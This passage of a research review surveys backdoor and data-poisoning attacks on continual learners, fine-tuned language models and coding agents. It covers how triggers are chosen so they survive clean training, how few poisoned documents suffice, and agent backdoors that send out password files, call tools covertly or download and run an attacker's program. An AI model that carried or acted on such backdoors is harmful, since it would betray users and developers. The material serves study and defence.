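A defender who knows only which task was poisoned can go back to a copy of the model saved before that task. The attacker plants a false memory after the model has learned the target task from clean data, so the saved copy has the correct knowledge and no backdoor. Saving copies of the model doesn't require storing old images. Going back does erase everything the model has learned since, which is one task if the poison was in the fifth of five tasks and four if it was in the second. The model can relearn the lost tasks only if their data still exist. Under generative replay, the defender also has to restore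 the old generator, because the current one may have learned to produce framed images.

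## Do the findings hold for large pretrained models that keep being updated?

The original experiments used small image classifiers. Many developers now take a large network that someone else trained on a broad collection of images or text and update it for their own purposes. Backdoors also work in large pretrained models, and some survive later training on clean data. But few experiments on these models test for a false memory, and the clearest test uses images.

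### Learned prompts on a frozen network

Prompt-based continual learning keeps a large pretrained network frozen and trains only a classifier and a pool of "prompts". Each prompt is a short list of numbers, rather than text, that the system feeds into the network along with an image to adjust its output. In L2P, an early prompt-based method, every prompt has a key, and the system picks the prompts whose keys best match the image's features. The learner doesn't need to store old images, which suits a developer who collects private data from several suppliers.

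In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) attacked six such methods. The attacker supplies the images for one class and wants the model to give that class's label to every image with the trigger. The attacker poisons at most 25 images, about 0.1% of the main collection, and leaves their labels correct. The attacker has no access to the victim's model or the other suppliers' images.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the trigger has to work on classes the attacker has no images of, survive while the victim keeps learning, and not turn into an ordinary adversarial pattern. They addressed the first two requirements by computing the trigger on a substitute learner that kept changing and was trained partly on public images. To check the third, they tested the trigger on unpoisoned models, which the founding papers did not do. One version made those models give the false label in 34%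 to 97% of cases, so it needed little or no poisoning to work. A different loss function reduced that figure to zero.

The table shows the attack success rate (%) after the last task when the poisoned class is in the first task. Each figure is the average of three runs and covers images from all tasks.

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76 | 99.56 | 98.24 |
| L2P-PGP | 99.33 | 99.36 | 98.84 |
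| DualPrompt | 99.57 | 99.26 | 96.17 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.83 | 99.17 | 97.01 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65 | 94.66 | 93.79 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16 | 96.55 | 71.27 |

Clean accuracy changed by about one point at most. CODA-Prompt resisted the attack best over 20 tasks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its use of all the prompts for every image, which lets clean prompts keep some influence when the trigger is present.

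A separate experiment comes much closer to a false memory. Nguyen and colleagues moved the poisoned class to the fourth of ten tasks, so L2P learned three tasks from clean data before the poison arrived and trained on six more clean tasks afterwards. The founding papers never tested that combination. After the tenth task, L2P gave the false label to 99.61% of triggered images. If each task counts equally, it mislabelled at least 98.7% of the triggered images from the first three tasks (the figure if every failure came from those tasks). Correctly labelled poison can therefore change a model's answers on earlier tasks. L2P's clean accuracy was only 62%, but that is far above chance with 200 classes.

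The frozen network probably helps the attacker, because feature drift, which should weaken a hidden-trigger attack on an ordinary continual learner, can't occur in layers that never change. Nguyen and colleagues also found that, in one of the methods, one prompt was the best match for triggered images and the worst match for clean ones. Later clean training would then be unlikely to change that prompt much, just as clean MNIST digits hardly change the weights under a black border.

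Freezing doesn't protect every backdoor, though. On a set of bird photographs split into five tasks, a version of Narcissus without the new adjustments ended with success rates of 10% to 58%, while the new attack ended above 99.9% (calculated from the reported differences).

### Contrastive learning on connected devices

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar examples similar features and different examples different features, often without labels. Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, consider its use on connected devices such as cameras and smart meters, whose data change as sensors age and habits shift. The learner minimises

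total loss = contrastive loss on (current data + stored examples) + λ · distillation loss

The distillation loss penalises changes in how the features of different examples relate to each other. Alfous and Kuniyilh argue that if poison has moved triggered inputs into the false label's feature cluster, both parts of the loss would help keep them there. They also argue that the backdoor could survive even if the developer replaced the final classifier.

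Their paper is mainly an analysis that classifies possible attacks and rates the dangers as "moderate", "high" or "very high" instead of comparing measured success rates. The argument is convincing if poisoned examples enter the store, because replay then keeps presenting the trigger. If the stored examples are all clean, the loss preserves the relations among clean examples but does not directly fix the position of a triggered one. The claim that contrastive learners retain backdoors longer than other continual learners is therefore still a hypothesis.

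### Language models that someone fine-tunes

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* includes a test on text as well as its image experiments. Guo and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on newsgroup posts in ten tasks of two topics each. During the first task, they added the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, to 10% of the posts about hockey so that the model would classify such posts as baseball. The attack succeeded 93.4% of the time on average, with a low of 85% on the last task.

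As in the image experiments, the attacker controls the training of the poisoned task. The continual-learning method activates a different set of neurons for each task, which helps the backdoor last. The name is also real evidence that a post is about baseball, so running the same posts through an unpoisoned model would show how much of the 93.4% comes from the backdoor.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their attack, P-Trojan, adds a trigger of 3 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request, which makes the model refuse to answer. The attacker plants the backdoor using the task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, then publishes the model. An unsuspecting user fine-tunes it on clean examples of that task, and then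 on programming and mathematics.

P-Trojan still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds. An ordinary trigger made of rare tokens did far worse. On the LLaMA model, its success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and to 2% after the second.

The attacker chooses trigger tokens for which the backdoor and the clean task have similar gradients, an idea that BadGCL later applied to graphs. For a small step of clean training with learning rate η (eta),

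change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

If the product of the two gradients is positive, a step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured a gradient similarity of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since 0.20 is also positive, clean training should slightly strengthen the rare-token backdoor under this formula. Instead, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the smallest model. The gradients may have diverged during training, and Cui and colleagues measured them at the network's last-layer features, not at the parameters that training changes. The similarity score may well indicate which backdoors will last, but this formula alone doesn't explain why.

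Another of their experiments bears on the 2020 claim that protecting old knowledge also protects misinformation. In the second round, they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without replaying clean, trigger-free examples of the sentiment task. Replaying them raised accuracy on that task from 81% to 88%, but it also preserved the backdoor, raising P-Trojan's success rate from 67% to 100%.

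Replay did not keep every trigger working. Cui and colleagues also tried one optimised for immediate success rather than persistence. On the LLaMA model, its success rate fell from 77% to 29% in the second round, even though that round included clean sentiment examples. So the 2020 claim holds for a backdoor the attacker has matched to the protected task, but much less well for others.

### Agents that write and run code

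Larger models show the same contrast. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair software. The attacker supplies a model that sends a file of passwords to an outside server when it reads a certain comment in the code. The developer fine-tunes the model on clean examples, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. PersistBD is a version of the backdoor that the attacker strengthens before release.

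| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | PersistBD: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor succeeded 100% of the time before the developer's training, so clean fine-tuning removed most of its effect. Reinforcement learning then changed little, but this may reflect the amount of training rather than the method, since the fine-tuning lasted 3,000 updates and the reinforcement learning only 150 steps. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points aren't meaningful. In another version of the test, the backdoor's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance.

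The attack on the 30-billion-parameter model would also be hard to hide. The original model solved 33.7% of a set of benchmark tasks, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would probably reject the second, even without knowing why it performed poorly.

False entries planted in an agent's stored notes are a different problem because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Poisoned reference documents also leave the weights unchanged. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an attack that used five such documents per question and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

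### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only add data, as in the founding papers. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

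The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but this had little effect on the result.

As with the faint frame, each poisoned example probably has a strong effect until the model has learned it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned samples to learn a backdoor. When they put many poisoned samples in the same batch, the model needed more samples in total.

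If image classifiers behave the same way, adding clean data to a task would not weaken the attack much, and the 1% rate in the founding papers is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty. That rate is about six times as many images on rotated MNIST as on split CIFAR-10. Nobody appears to have tested this for false memories.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests. The poisoned examples paired harmful requests and a trigger with compliant answers, and an equal number of clean examples paired harmful requests with refusals. The fine-tuned model complied when the trigger was present and mostly refused otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

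This is probably the closest a language model has come to a false memory, since poisoned data introduced later overrides something the model had already learned. As in the original attack on generative replay, the poisoned examples come from the old task, so the result doesn't show that a trigger learned on one kind of request would work on another.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold (calculated), so these runs are a weaker test of whether the poisoned share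 matters than Souly and colleagues' runs, but they show that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

Placing even 250 documents may take considerable effort. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text in a training collection through website comments would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would need to target about 190,000 pages (calculated), which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

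### Does later clean training wear the effect off?

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor in a large pretrained model, but slowly and not always. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. In one test, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. To use invented figures, a backdoor that loses 10 points between steps 10 and 100 would take until step 1,000 to lose another 10. The rate of decline also depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they tried only three mixtures, too few to reveal a pattern. Clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which helps the attacker because a tester is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

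After pretraining, developers usually train a language model in several more stages to follow instructions and behave safely. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive this post-training. They used fairly small models and a simple procedure, and they consider it an open question whether backdoors would survive realistic training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that survived later clean fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. Most of the successful poison was ordinary prose stating that a trigger called for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

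When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages of clean training. The rate had been low before these stages because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean training therefore made the backdoor effective. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

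Hu and colleagues count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, so their 92.7% success rate isn't comparable with the other rates here. It is compatible with an average as low as 8% per attempt (calculated, treating the attempts as independent), though even 8% would be dangerous in an agent that handles many requests. The 0.1% dose of poison was also large, at 100 million tokens, or about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents (calculated). With only 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was still above zero.

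### Could a person notice these triggers?

| Test | Model | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Clean training after the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Frozen image network with learned prompts | 25 correctly labelled images | Fairly faint in training, three times as strong in use | 0 to 19 tasks |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* | BERT | Training of one task | Visible name | 9 tasks |
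| Cui and colleagues | Language models, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | The model before release | Visible tokens | 2 rounds of fine-tuning |
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding models, 3 to 30 billion | The model before release | Visible code comment | 3,000 updates, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Language models, 0.6 to 13 billion | 250 documents | Visible odd string | None |
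| Souly and colleagues, German | Language model, 6.9 billion | Part of the training text | Three visible Latin-sounding words | At least 1,700 steps in the main test |
| Hu and colleagues | Language models, 0.6 to 4 billion | Up to 0.1% of the training text | Ordinary file path, or a visible odd string | 3 stages |

None of the text experiments used a trigger that people cannot see. The image trigger in *Attack on Prompt* comes closest, but at full strength it would probably be noticeable. It can change a pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels in training and 48 in use, compared with about 2.5 for the faint frame on photographs.

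A visible text trigger can also escape notice by looking ordinary. Few people would be suspicious of a file path with a company's name in it, and the victim's own computer may supply the path without any help from the attacker. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the path succeeded 92.7% of the time, while a string of ten unusual characters succeeded only 10.5% of the time. The triggers also differed in where they appeared, with the path in the user's own request and the string usually in material attached to it. But placing the string elsewhere in the request raised its success rate only to 12.5%, so its position there explains little of the gap.
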